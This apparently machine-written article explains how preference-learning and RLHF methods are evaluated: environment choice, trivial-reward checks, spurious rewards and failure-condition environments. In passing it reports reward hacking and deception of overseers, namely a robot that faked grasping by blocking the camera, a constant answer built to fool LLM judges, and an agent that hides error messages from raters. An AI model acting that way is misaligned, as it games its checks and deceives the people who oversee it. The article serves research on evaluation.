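# Choosing test environments and reporting failure cases when evaluating preference-learning methods

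## How preference-learning methods work and how they are usually tested

A preference-learning method trains an AI system from judgments about which of two behaviours or answers is better. Engineers use these methods when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it, as with a robot's backflip or a helpful reply to an open question. The best-known family, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard step in turning large language models into assistants. RLHF uses an older technique, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible.

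Anyone evaluating a preference-learning method has to choose environments, which are the task worlds where the trained system acts, such as games, simulated robots, or sets of prompts with a way of judging the answers. That choice can determine which method looks best. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran the same reinforcement-learning algorithms on two standard versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. On the version from OpenAI's Gym collection, two algorithms that learn a model of the robot's physics did as well as or better than a simpler algorithm. On the version from DeepMind's Control Suite, those two earned no reward over 30 repeated runs, while the simpler algorithm made some progress. Only the Gym version ends an attempt when the robot falls, but switching that rule off in Gym did not account for most of the gap. These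 algorithms learn from a given reward rather than from preferences, but preference-learning methods contain algorithms of this kind, so their results can depend on the environment in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already reported that no single algorithm performed best on every robot in even a small simulated set.

Language models show similar reversals. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods on models of several sizes, using the same data and code. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the preference method SimPO ranked last of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with 38.7% of answers correct, but first of the same five at 7 billion, with 85.8%. The gap between methods also depended on the task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best method beat the worst by 19.3 percentage points on GSM8K but by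 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Formatting explains part of the reversal, because the scoring was strict about format and SimPO's answers at 7 billion parameters followed the expected format unusually well.

Rankings are sometimes more stable than this. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared seventeen algorithms on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue, and found that mostly the same few ranked near the top across tasks. They used only one model size, 2 billion parameters, so they could not have detected a reversal like the one Li found. They also complained that new methods are usually compared with few and inconsistent baselines.

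Preference-learning methods are usually tested by their inventors, who also choose the tasks and the competing methods. Evidence from other fields suggests how this can affect results. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and found that 106 evaluated a method introduced in the same article. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, followed 19 pairs of methods for preparing genetic data. The newer method of each pair beat the older one 18 times out of 19 in the papers that introduced it, but won only 64.3% of the comparisons in later papers by people who had invented neither. The newer methods were still better on average, but by much less than their inventors reported.

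Inventors can favor their own methods without being dishonest, because they look for a bug when the new method does badly but accept a bad result for a rival without checking. The choice of tasks can add to this bias. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 studies of methods for picking out the useful columns in a dataset, and found that new methods beat every rival on 78% of the reported datasets on average. They point out that a researcher with enough computing power can try many datasets and report the ones where the new method wins. The new method won on every dataset in the sampled papers from before 2010, which averaged 3.4 datasets each, and on 68.5% of datasets in those from 2020 onward, which averaged 11. The larger number of datasets may explain the drop, but the field also matured in those years.

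### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the four-step version of the training loop that later work on language models adopted.

1. The policy, which is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation, acts in the environment. At the start it acts at random.
2. The program cuts short stretches out of that behaviour, called segments, and shows them in pairs to a person. The person picks the better one, declares a tie, or declines to judge.
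3. A neural network called the reward model learns to score behaviour in such a way that the preferred segments get the higher totals.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score.

The steps run in parallel and repeat. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the reward model has never scored, and new comparisons correct the scores there. The reward model also saves a lot of labour by replacing human feedback almost all the time. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

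Step 3 needs a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which works much like chess ratings: the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Let $R_1$ be the sum of the reward model's scores over every moment of segment 1, and $R_2$ the same sum for segment 2. The predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1 is

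$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the comparisons collected so far:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\,\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\,\right]$$

Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the person chose segment 1, $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_2 = 1$ if they chose segment 2, and both are $1/2$ for a tie. The sum excludes pairs that the person could not judge.

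Suppose the reward model gives segment 1 a total of 2.0 and segment 2 a total of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the person chooses segment 1 is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the person chooses segment 1, the comparison adds $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss. If the person chooses segment 2, it adds $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and the next adjustment raises segment 2's scores and lowers segment 1's. A reward model that gave every segment the same total would predict 0.5 each time, for a loss of 0.69 per comparison. An average loss near 0.69 on clear choices therefore means the network has learned nothing useful from the labels.

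The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so the absolute level of a learned score has no meaning, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores before training the policy on them. They also changed the basic method in two ways. First, they assumed that one human answer in ten is random, which lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and keeps every prediction at or below 0.95. A single wrong answer on an obvious pair then adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, whereas the plain formula sets no limit. Second, they trained several reward networks on different samples of the labels and asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks, this selection did worse than picking pairs at random.

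### The hidden-score test

A policy can raise the reward model's score while doing something useless, so the experimenter needs a measure that doesn't depend on the reward model. The standard solution is to use a task that already has a score, such as points in a game or distance covered by a robot. The experimenter hides this score, called the true reward, from the method, trains the policy only on answers to preference questions, and then measures the policy by the true reward. The answers may come from a person or from a simulated teacher, a program that looks up the true reward of the two segments in each question and prefers the one with more.

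If every stated preference agrees with the totals of some true reward, a policy that learns from those preferences should earn a high total of that reward. Researchers usually judge whether the total is high by comparing it with the total earned by a second policy, trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm directly on the true reward. Without this comparison, a low score is hard to interpret, because the preferences may have failed to convey the task or the algorithm may be unable to learn the task from any reward.

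Researchers still work this way. The robot-arm experiments in *SENIOR* (2025) use a scripted teacher instead of a human expert to save time, and treat direct training on the true reward as the upper limit. Those in *PB²* (2025) do the same, with a teacher that answers at random when two segments score almost alike. The weakness of this design is that it requires a task with a true reward to hide. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many applications have no such reward, and these are the applications for which people want preference learning. Researchers therefore test methods on tasks that don't need them and hope the results carry over to tasks that do.

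### The 2017 experiment

The experiment by Christiano and colleagues is still the template for testing these methods. They used eight simulated robot tasks, including Hopper, a swimmer, a running "Cheetah", an "Ant", and a pendulum to balance on a cart. They also used seven Atari games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They took this set of games from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), whose method had achieved the best results at the time on six of the seven. Reusing an existing set guards against hand-picking favourable games, but it also means using games that other people chose for another purpose, which here was learning to play from raw pixels.

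Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each pair. They answered 700 queries for a robot task and 5,500 for a game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The researchers had first removed clues that could give away the goal, such as the score on the Atari screen. They then compared the policy trained on human comparisons with policies trained by a simulated teacher and by the true reward.

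On the robots, 700 labels were enough to come close to direct training on every task. Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On Ant, however, human labels worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. With 1,400 simulated labels, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward itself. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that the learned reward gives credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to reward. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues added that subtle differences in reward scale, or a training term that encourages exploration, might also be responsible.

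Atari games were harder for the method. With simulated labels, it matched or nearly matched training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. It reached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout, although it improved a good deal on both. Human labels worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. In Enduro, a driving game, it outperformed the policy trained on the true reward. Random driving hardly ever overtakes another car, so the true reward gives an untrained policy little to learn from, while the human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

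Each human result comes from a single run, while the results for the other conditions are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. A small difference between people and the simulated teacher on any one task could therefore be chance. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks.

The strangest failure came when the researchers gathered all the preferences at the start of training instead of throughout it. On Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. A simulated teacher had labelled the preferences using the true reward, so human error cannot be the cause. Christiano and colleagues explained that the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part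 of the true reward.

That explanation is fairly well supported, because the researchers had changed the timing of the labels and could compare the result with the normal loop. Their explanation for Qbert, that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to judge, is weaker. It fits the simulated teacher's success on the same game, since a program that looks up the score cannot get confused, but they reported no Qbert run with longer clips, which would have tested it. They gave no explanation for Space Invaders or Breakout. The paper records no predictions made before the runs for any of these games, so every explanation in it came after the result. Lange and colleagues describe the general risk that readers will mistake a hypothesis fitted to a finding afterwards for a prediction, and so trust the finding more than they should.

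OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, describes another failure. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth. A simulated teacher that reads the object's true position would not have counted this as a grasp, so an evaluation that used only such a teacher would have missed the failure.

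OpenAI applied the loop to language models in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, with people comparing pairs of summaries instead of pairs of clips. Anthropic applied it to assistants of up to 52 billion parameters, in work reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) still uses a reward model trained on preferences to score open-ended quality, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

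*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a hidden-score test in which a fixed reward model with 70 billion parameters stands in for the true reward. The model generates up to 300,000 preferences, which are used to train much smaller reward models. Because the large model was itself trained, a high score on this test measures agreement with that model, which may differ from agreement with people.

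### What a reader wants from an evaluation

Readers of such an evaluation want to know whether the method caused the success, where it stops working, and how widely the result applies. A good hidden score does not prove that the method caused the success. On Ant and Enduro, the same learning algorithm did worse with a simulated teacher than with people, so much of the success came from the raters' guidance. An environment can also reveal the goal by itself, or be so easy that almost any reward would work.

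A method's limits are harder to learn from the usual report. The 2017 paper reports that its method failed on Qbert with human labels, but readers can't tell from it whether the method would fail on another game with confusing clips. When the paper appeared, nobody had tested whether confusing clips caused the failure.

How far a result generalises depends on how the test tasks were chosen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a single dominant benchmark favours methods that happen to suit its quirks, but having several benchmarks lets researchers pick the ones on which their models do best. Good results on seven Atari games are evidence about other games only if the evaluator can specify the wider class of tasks that the seven represent. Voelcker and colleagues found that reinforcement learning papers rarely justify their choice of benchmark.

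## Checking that the task needs a learned reward

A high hidden score is evidence for a preference-learning method only if the policy could not have reached it without the preferences. An evaluator can test this by training the policy without them, on a trivial reward that carries no information about the task, such as zero at every moment. If the policy still does well, success on that task doesn't show that the method learned a good reward. The evaluator should then drop the task, or flag it so that readers don't count it as a success for the method.

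The check needs no preference labels, so an evaluator can run it before recruiting any raters:

1. Train the learning algorithm on the true reward and confirm that it learns the task.
2. Train the same algorithm on a reward of zero, with the same data, settings and amount of training.
3. Train it on a constant reward. If an attempt can end early, try both a positive and a negative constant.
4. Score a policy that acts at random.
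5. Repeat the training runs several times and compare all the policies by the true reward.

### Results on seventeen datasets

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran a version of this check on 17 datasets, and most of the datasets failed. Their method uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. The recordings came from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning. Its tasks include making simulated robots run or hop forward, moving a ball to a point in a maze, controlling traffic, and operating a robot arm in a kitchen. In the names of the robot datasets, "random" means that a random policy produced the recordings, "medium" a half-trained policy and "expert" a fully trained one, while "replay" means that the recordings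 were made during training.

The researchers trained a policy on each dataset in three ways: with the true reward, with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. They used an algorithm called advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and averaged the scores over three runs. They also scored a random policy. Let $T$ be the score from training on the true reward, $B$ the best of the other three scores, and $W$ the worst of them. Their degradation percentage is

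$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(T-B,\ 0)}{T-W}\times 100\%$$

On Maze2D-umaze, the true reward gave a score of 104.4, the average reward 56.5, the zero reward 55.0 and the random policy 49.5. The gap to the best alternative is 104.4 − 56.5 = 47.9, and the gap to the worst is 104.4 − 49.5 = 54.9. Degradation is 47.9 / 54.9, or about 87%, so this task needs an informative reward. On HalfCheetah-medium, the scores in the same order were 4096.0, 3984.4, 3898.3 and −285.8. The gaps are 111.6 and 4381.8, so degradation is only about 2.5%, and replacing the reward with a constant barely lowered the policy's score.

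The table shows all 17 datasets, with the percentages that Shin and colleagues printed and the percentages that follow from their printed scores.

| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Printed % | Recomputed % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-ring-random | −166.2 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −42.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
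| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| HalfCheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | −285.8 | 3830.2 | 3934.7 | 4138.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | 4096.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
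| HalfCheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1127.4 | 1045.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 1152.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 18.3 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hopper-expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
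| Kitchen-mixed | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Kitchen-partial | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five datasets for their main experiments: the two mazes, Flow-merge-random, HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete. They also reported results on most of the datasets that failed the threshold. On one of these, HalfCheetah-medium, their learned rewards scored between 94.4 and 103.0 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100. The average reward, which requires no preferences, scores 97.5 on the same scale, so the high scores on this dataset are not evidence that the preferences helped.

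The printed percentages for two of the Kitchen datasets don't follow from the printed scores. In all three Kitchen rows, at least one trivial reward did as well as the true reward, so the formula gives 0%. Rounding could explain the 25.0% for Kitchen-complete, because scores of 0.340 and 0.255 would both print as 0.3 and give 25%. It can't explain the 16.7% for Kitchen-mixed, where the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. Either a score or the percentage in that row must be wrong. Kitchen-complete is a doubtful choice in any case, because its printed degradation was 0.0%, 12.0% and 14.3% with the three other algorithms that Shin and colleagues tried.

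### Why expert recordings hide the reward's role

An offline algorithm can't try out an action to see what happens, so it stays close to the actions in its recordings. If an expert made all the recordings, staying close to them is enough to do well, whatever the reward. AWR makes this easy to see. It trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, and gives each action the weight

$$w = e^{(R-V)/\beta}$$

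where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action in the recording, $V$ is the total that the algorithm expects from that situation, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the weights favour actions that did better than expected. With a reward of zero everywhere, $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every action gets a weight of $e^0 = 1$. AWR then copies all the recorded actions equally, which is plain imitation, also known as behavioural cloning.

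The best evidence for this explanation comes from BEAR, a different algorithm. On HalfCheetah-expert, BEAR scored 11,329.1 with the true reward, 11,268.9 with the average reward and 10,627.6 with zero. AWR scored only 467.8 on the same recordings with the true reward, so its degradation of 0% compares one poor policy with another. The first step of the check is meant to catch such cases. BEAR has the same problem on Maze2D-medium, where it scored 18.6 with the true reward, below a random policy's 44.8. The formula also gives 0% there, only because BEAR failed to learn the task.

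Shin and colleagues recommend recordings of random behaviour or of many different tasks. In the maze recordings, the ball travels between randomly chosen points, so a policy that copies everything wanders, and finding the useful stretches requires an informative reward. Varied recordings don't guarantee a pass, though, since Hopper-random scored 0% with AWR.

### How arbitrary the threshold is

Shin and colleagues say they chose 20% to leave their method enough room to improve on trivial rewards. There is no theoretical reason to prefer 20% to 10% or 40%. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), used the same scores but a threshold of 25% and a formula that divided by the size of $T$ instead of by $T - W$. On HalfCheetah-random, the older formula gives 59.3 / 11.0, or 539%, and the newer one gives 59.3 / 296.8, or 20%.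 The newer formula is better because the older one produces huge percentages when $T$ happens to be near zero.

Both versions kept the same five datasets. In each version, the threshold equals the lowest printed percentage among the five: 25.0% for Kitchen-complete in 2021 and 20.0% for HalfCheetah-random in 2023. The second figure is 19.98% before rounding, so it fails the stated rule of "over 20%". The researchers may have fitted the threshold to a list they already had, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, the selection was unaffected, because any threshold from 17% to 19.9% would have given the same five datasets in both versions.

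The choice of formula can matter more. With BEAR and a threshold of 20%, only HalfCheetah-random passes under the older formula and only Maze2D-umaze passes under the newer one. The result also depends on the learning algorithm; on HalfCheetah-medium-replay, degradation under the newer formula is 4.6% with AWR but 73% with CQL. Evaluators should therefore run the check with the algorithm they will use in the evaluation, choose the formula and threshold beforehand, and publish the scores as well as the percentages. An average of three runs is precise enough to distinguish 3% from 87%, but not to show whether a task with a result of 19.98% is really below a 20% threshold.

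### Clues built into the environment

On Hopper-random, the constant reward scored 129.8, slightly above the true reward's 123.3, but the zero reward scored only 29.1. A constant reward carries more information than a zero reward when attempts can end early. An attempt on Hopper ends when the robot falls. If every moment earns the same positive amount, a robot that stays up longer collects more, so the constant reward teaches it not to fall. Shin and colleagues point out that, with a constant reward, AWR gives more weight to longer recordings.

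The scores fit this explanation. The constant reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. On the five HalfCheetah datasets, where every attempt lasts equally long, it did better on three and worse on two.

Some reward functions include a constant bonus for every moment that the robot stays up, which has the same effect. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation-learning algorithms, describes CartPole and MountainCar as extreme cases. In CartPole, an attempt ends when a balanced pole falls, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. A method can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative, because a positive constant is enough to train the agent to keep the pole up and a negative constant is enough to train it to reach the hilltop quickly.

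Preference comparisons don't fix the absolute level of a learned reward, and that level affects the policy if attempts can end early. Suppose a learned reward averages 0.2 per moment. A robot that stays up for 1,000 moments collects 200, and one that falls after 100 collects 20. If we subtract 1 from every moment's reward, the predicted preferences stay the same, but staying up now earns −800 and falling earns −80, so the policy learns to fall. If every attempt lasts 1,000 moments, the subtraction lowers every policy's total by the same 1,000 points and doesn't change how the policies rank.

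In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of constant rewards with two tiny diagnostic tasks. In both, the policy can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the attempt. Each step earns +1 in the first task, so the best policy avoids the third state, and −1 in the second, so the best policy enters it. They tested three implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that imitates expert demonstrations. Two matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second, and the other did the opposite. An evaluator who used only one of these tasks would have mistaken a built-in bias towards long or short attempts for skill.

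Freire and colleagues also tested an implementation of the 2017 preference method. Some runs matched the expert and others were no better than random. The implementation compared segments of equal length, which all had the same total reward, so the reward model learned nothing from the comparisons and kept its random initial values. These values determined whether the policy kept going or stopped.

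Christiano and colleagues removed such clues from their 2017 experiment. In the robot tasks, they penalized falls instead of ending the attempt, and the method had to learn this penalty from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the policy, so that play appeared to be one continuous game. They also blanked out the on-screen score, the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Otherwise, a reward model that takes the screen as input could learn to read the score and ignore the play.

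By default, the imitation library now blocks training with three reward-learning algorithms, including the 2017 preference method, on tasks where attempts vary in length. Users can override this, and the documentation lists some acceptable reasons for doing so. One is that the ending provides only a small clue relative to the difficulty of the task, as when an attempt at solving a Rubik's cube ends if the robot falls over. Users who override the default for this reason should, according to the documentation, disclose the clue prominently.

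### Random rewards for language models

For language models, the check should use a random reward instead of a constant one. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer gets the same reward, none differs from the average and the model doesn't change, so a constant reward always appears to fail. A reward decided by a coin toss for each answer does change the model, but contains no information about which answers are good.

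In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on maths problems, where a program can normally check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points from 49.4%. Coin-toss rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1. The same spurious rewards usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

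The experiment didn't involve preferences, but a preference-learning method that trains the same model with the same algorithm could get the same improvement without learning a useful reward. The result is another reason to distrust a fixed threshold. With the untrained model in place of the random policy, Shin and colleagues' formula gives a degradation of (29.1 − 21.4) / 29.1, or 26%. MATH-500 would pass a 20% threshold even though random coin-toss rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain.

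Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code, and that these answers were more often correct. After training on spurious rewards, that share rose above 90%. They traced the coin-toss result to clipping, a limit that GRPO places on how far one update can change the model. With random rewards, clipping reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, whether a run improved or got worse depended on chance.

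Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame memorised test questions instead. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. A Llama model of similar size did so in 3.8%. On a test released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problems. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to the prompt format, since before training it scored far better without the official chat template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account with an analysis of the model's internal activity.

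Memorisation can't explain everything, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used generated arithmetic problems, and found that coin-toss rewards helped some versions of an OLMo model. They compared a version from the end of its general training with one from slightly later, after it had started on more selective, task-focused data. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9.

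When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other fifteen runs must have averaged a gain of less than half a point. An evaluator who ran this test once could have concluded either that random rewards work very well or that they do nothing. This may partly explain the conflicting reports that *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes, which include experiments where random rewards made reasoning worse.

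A review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), leaves the cause open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. An evaluator can guard against the problem without knowing its cause. The coin-toss run should use the same starting model, prompts and number of training steps as the real method, and both should be run several times. The gain over coin tosses, unlike the gain over the untrained model, then measures how much the preferences contributed. Shao and colleagues also recommend testing on more than one family of models, and Wu and colleagues recommend problems that the model can't have seen.

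In a preference-learning experiment, setting each answer's reward by a new coin toss is a cleaner test than training a reward model on randomised preference labels. A reward model trained on random labels still gives every answer a fixed score, and that score might happen to favour something useful, such as short answers.

### A constant answer under automatic judges

Open-ended answers have no program to check them, so evaluators often use another language model as a judge. The judge needs a check too, using a trivial policy instead of a trivial reward. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same answer to every request. The paper reports that the null model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers with those of a reference model. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on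 MT-Bench, two other popular tests with automatic judges.

The researchers wrote the answer specifically to fool the judges, although they assumed no access to the test questions. An ordinary constant answer, such as a polite refusal, might score close to zero, so the result doesn't show that honest methods get their win rates from the same weakness. But a high win rate is possible without a single relevant answer, and training that rewards high judge scores could find such weaknesses by itself. Evaluators should include a plain constant answer among the baselines and read a sample of the winning answers.

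### When a failed task is still useful

One objection to the check is that it discards tasks that could measure something other than the total score, such as safety or the number of labels a method needs. The objection is fair for safety. Shin and colleagues built a maze in which the ball should reach its goal without crossing a forbidden region, and after 25 queries their method learned to take a longer route around it. Even if a trivial reward had brought the ball to its goal, the task could still test whether the ball avoids the region. The evaluator only needs to repeat the check on the safety measure. If a policy trained on a trivial reward often enters the region, then a preference-trained policy that stays out is evidence that the preferences worked.

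The objection is weaker for label efficiency. On HalfCheetah-medium, a policy trained without labels scores 97.5 out of 100, so a plot of score against number of labels would be almost flat, and a method that needs 10 labels would look much like one that needs 1,000. The evaluator could still measure how often the reward model predicts the right answer on unseen comparisons, as Shin and colleagues did. This tests the reward model directly but doesn't show whether a better one would improve the policy.

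An evaluator can also make a failed environment usable by changing the goal. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random attempts at a version of CartPole in which every attempt lasts 200 steps, and used the same recordings to teach opposite behaviours. In the recordings, the pole spun clockwise in view for about 71 steps per attempt and counter-clockwise for about 72. The policy trained to spin it clockwise did so for 128 steps, and the policy trained to spin it counter-clockwise did so for 190. A trivial reward is the same for both goals, so it can't teach a policy to spin the pole in whichever direction the preferences favour.

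## Choosing environments where the method should fail

Tasks that pass the trivial-reward check can show that a method works, but not where it stops working. To find its limits, an evaluator needs failure conditions, which are stated properties of an environment, teacher or dataset under which the method shouldn't work. Large, realistic tasks are a poor place to look for them, because a low score there has too many possible causes. It is easier to test one assumption at a time:

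1. List what the method assumes about the task, the person stating the preferences and the data.
2. For each assumption, find or build the smallest environment that breaks it and leaves the others intact.
3. Write down what the policy will do if the broken assumption matters.
4. Run the method on the same environment with the assumption restored. If it still fails, the cause lies elsewhere.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) includes six gridworld tasks of this kind. In the simplest, an agent must carry a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings of agents that walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. The policy would then stop anywhere and wait. This behaviour is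 specific enough to recognise and differs from the aimless wandering of a policy that has learned nothing.

The table shows the procedure applied to the 2017 preference method and later methods based on it. Besides the gridworlds, the environments in the table come from the diagnostic tasks of Freire and colleagues and from three other papers: *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

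| Assumption | Small environment that breaks it | Sign of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model can tell what matters from what merely accompanies it | A walk to a goal with a glass of water that settles whenever the agent stops | The agent stops anywhere and waits | Chen and colleagues |
| Training situations resemble test situations | Fetching a key, where most keys are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test | The agent picks up a yellow object that isn't a key | Chen and colleagues |
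| The reward model receives every input that the preferences depend on | A feeding robot whose reward model gets no information about the food | The spoon reaches the mouth, but the food falls off | Tien and colleagues |
| The rater sees everything that matters | Installing software when the agent can hide error messages | The agent hides errors | Lang and colleagues |
| The policy comes across good behaviour, so that raters can compare it | Ten two-way choices in a row, with a reward only if all ten are right | The policy settles into a dead end | Freire and colleagues |
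| The reward model can ignore irrelevant inputs | A 5-by-5 grid where the agent's position comes with 20 random numbers | The policy doesn't stay on the rewarded cell | Freire and colleagues |
| Segments of equal length show whether ending an attempt is good | A pair of three-state tasks, one that rewards long attempts and one that rewards short ones | Some runs match the expert and others are no better than random | Freire and colleagues |
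| The finished reward model can train a new policy | Two rooms, with a reward for staying in one of them | New policies leave for a spot in the other room | McKinney and colleagues |

### Misleading correlations

Chen and colleagues planted their misleading clues, whereas Tien and colleagues looked for robot tasks that already contained some. They wanted tasks with what they call reward misidentification, where a reward model predicts preferences well on unseen comparisons but produces a bad policy. They chose Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

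For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then made 324 recordings of it, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so that the recordings ranged from excellent to useless. A simulated teacher compared every pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a policy on the learned reward and averaged the results of three runs.

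| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward given to the first policy | Learned reward given to the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

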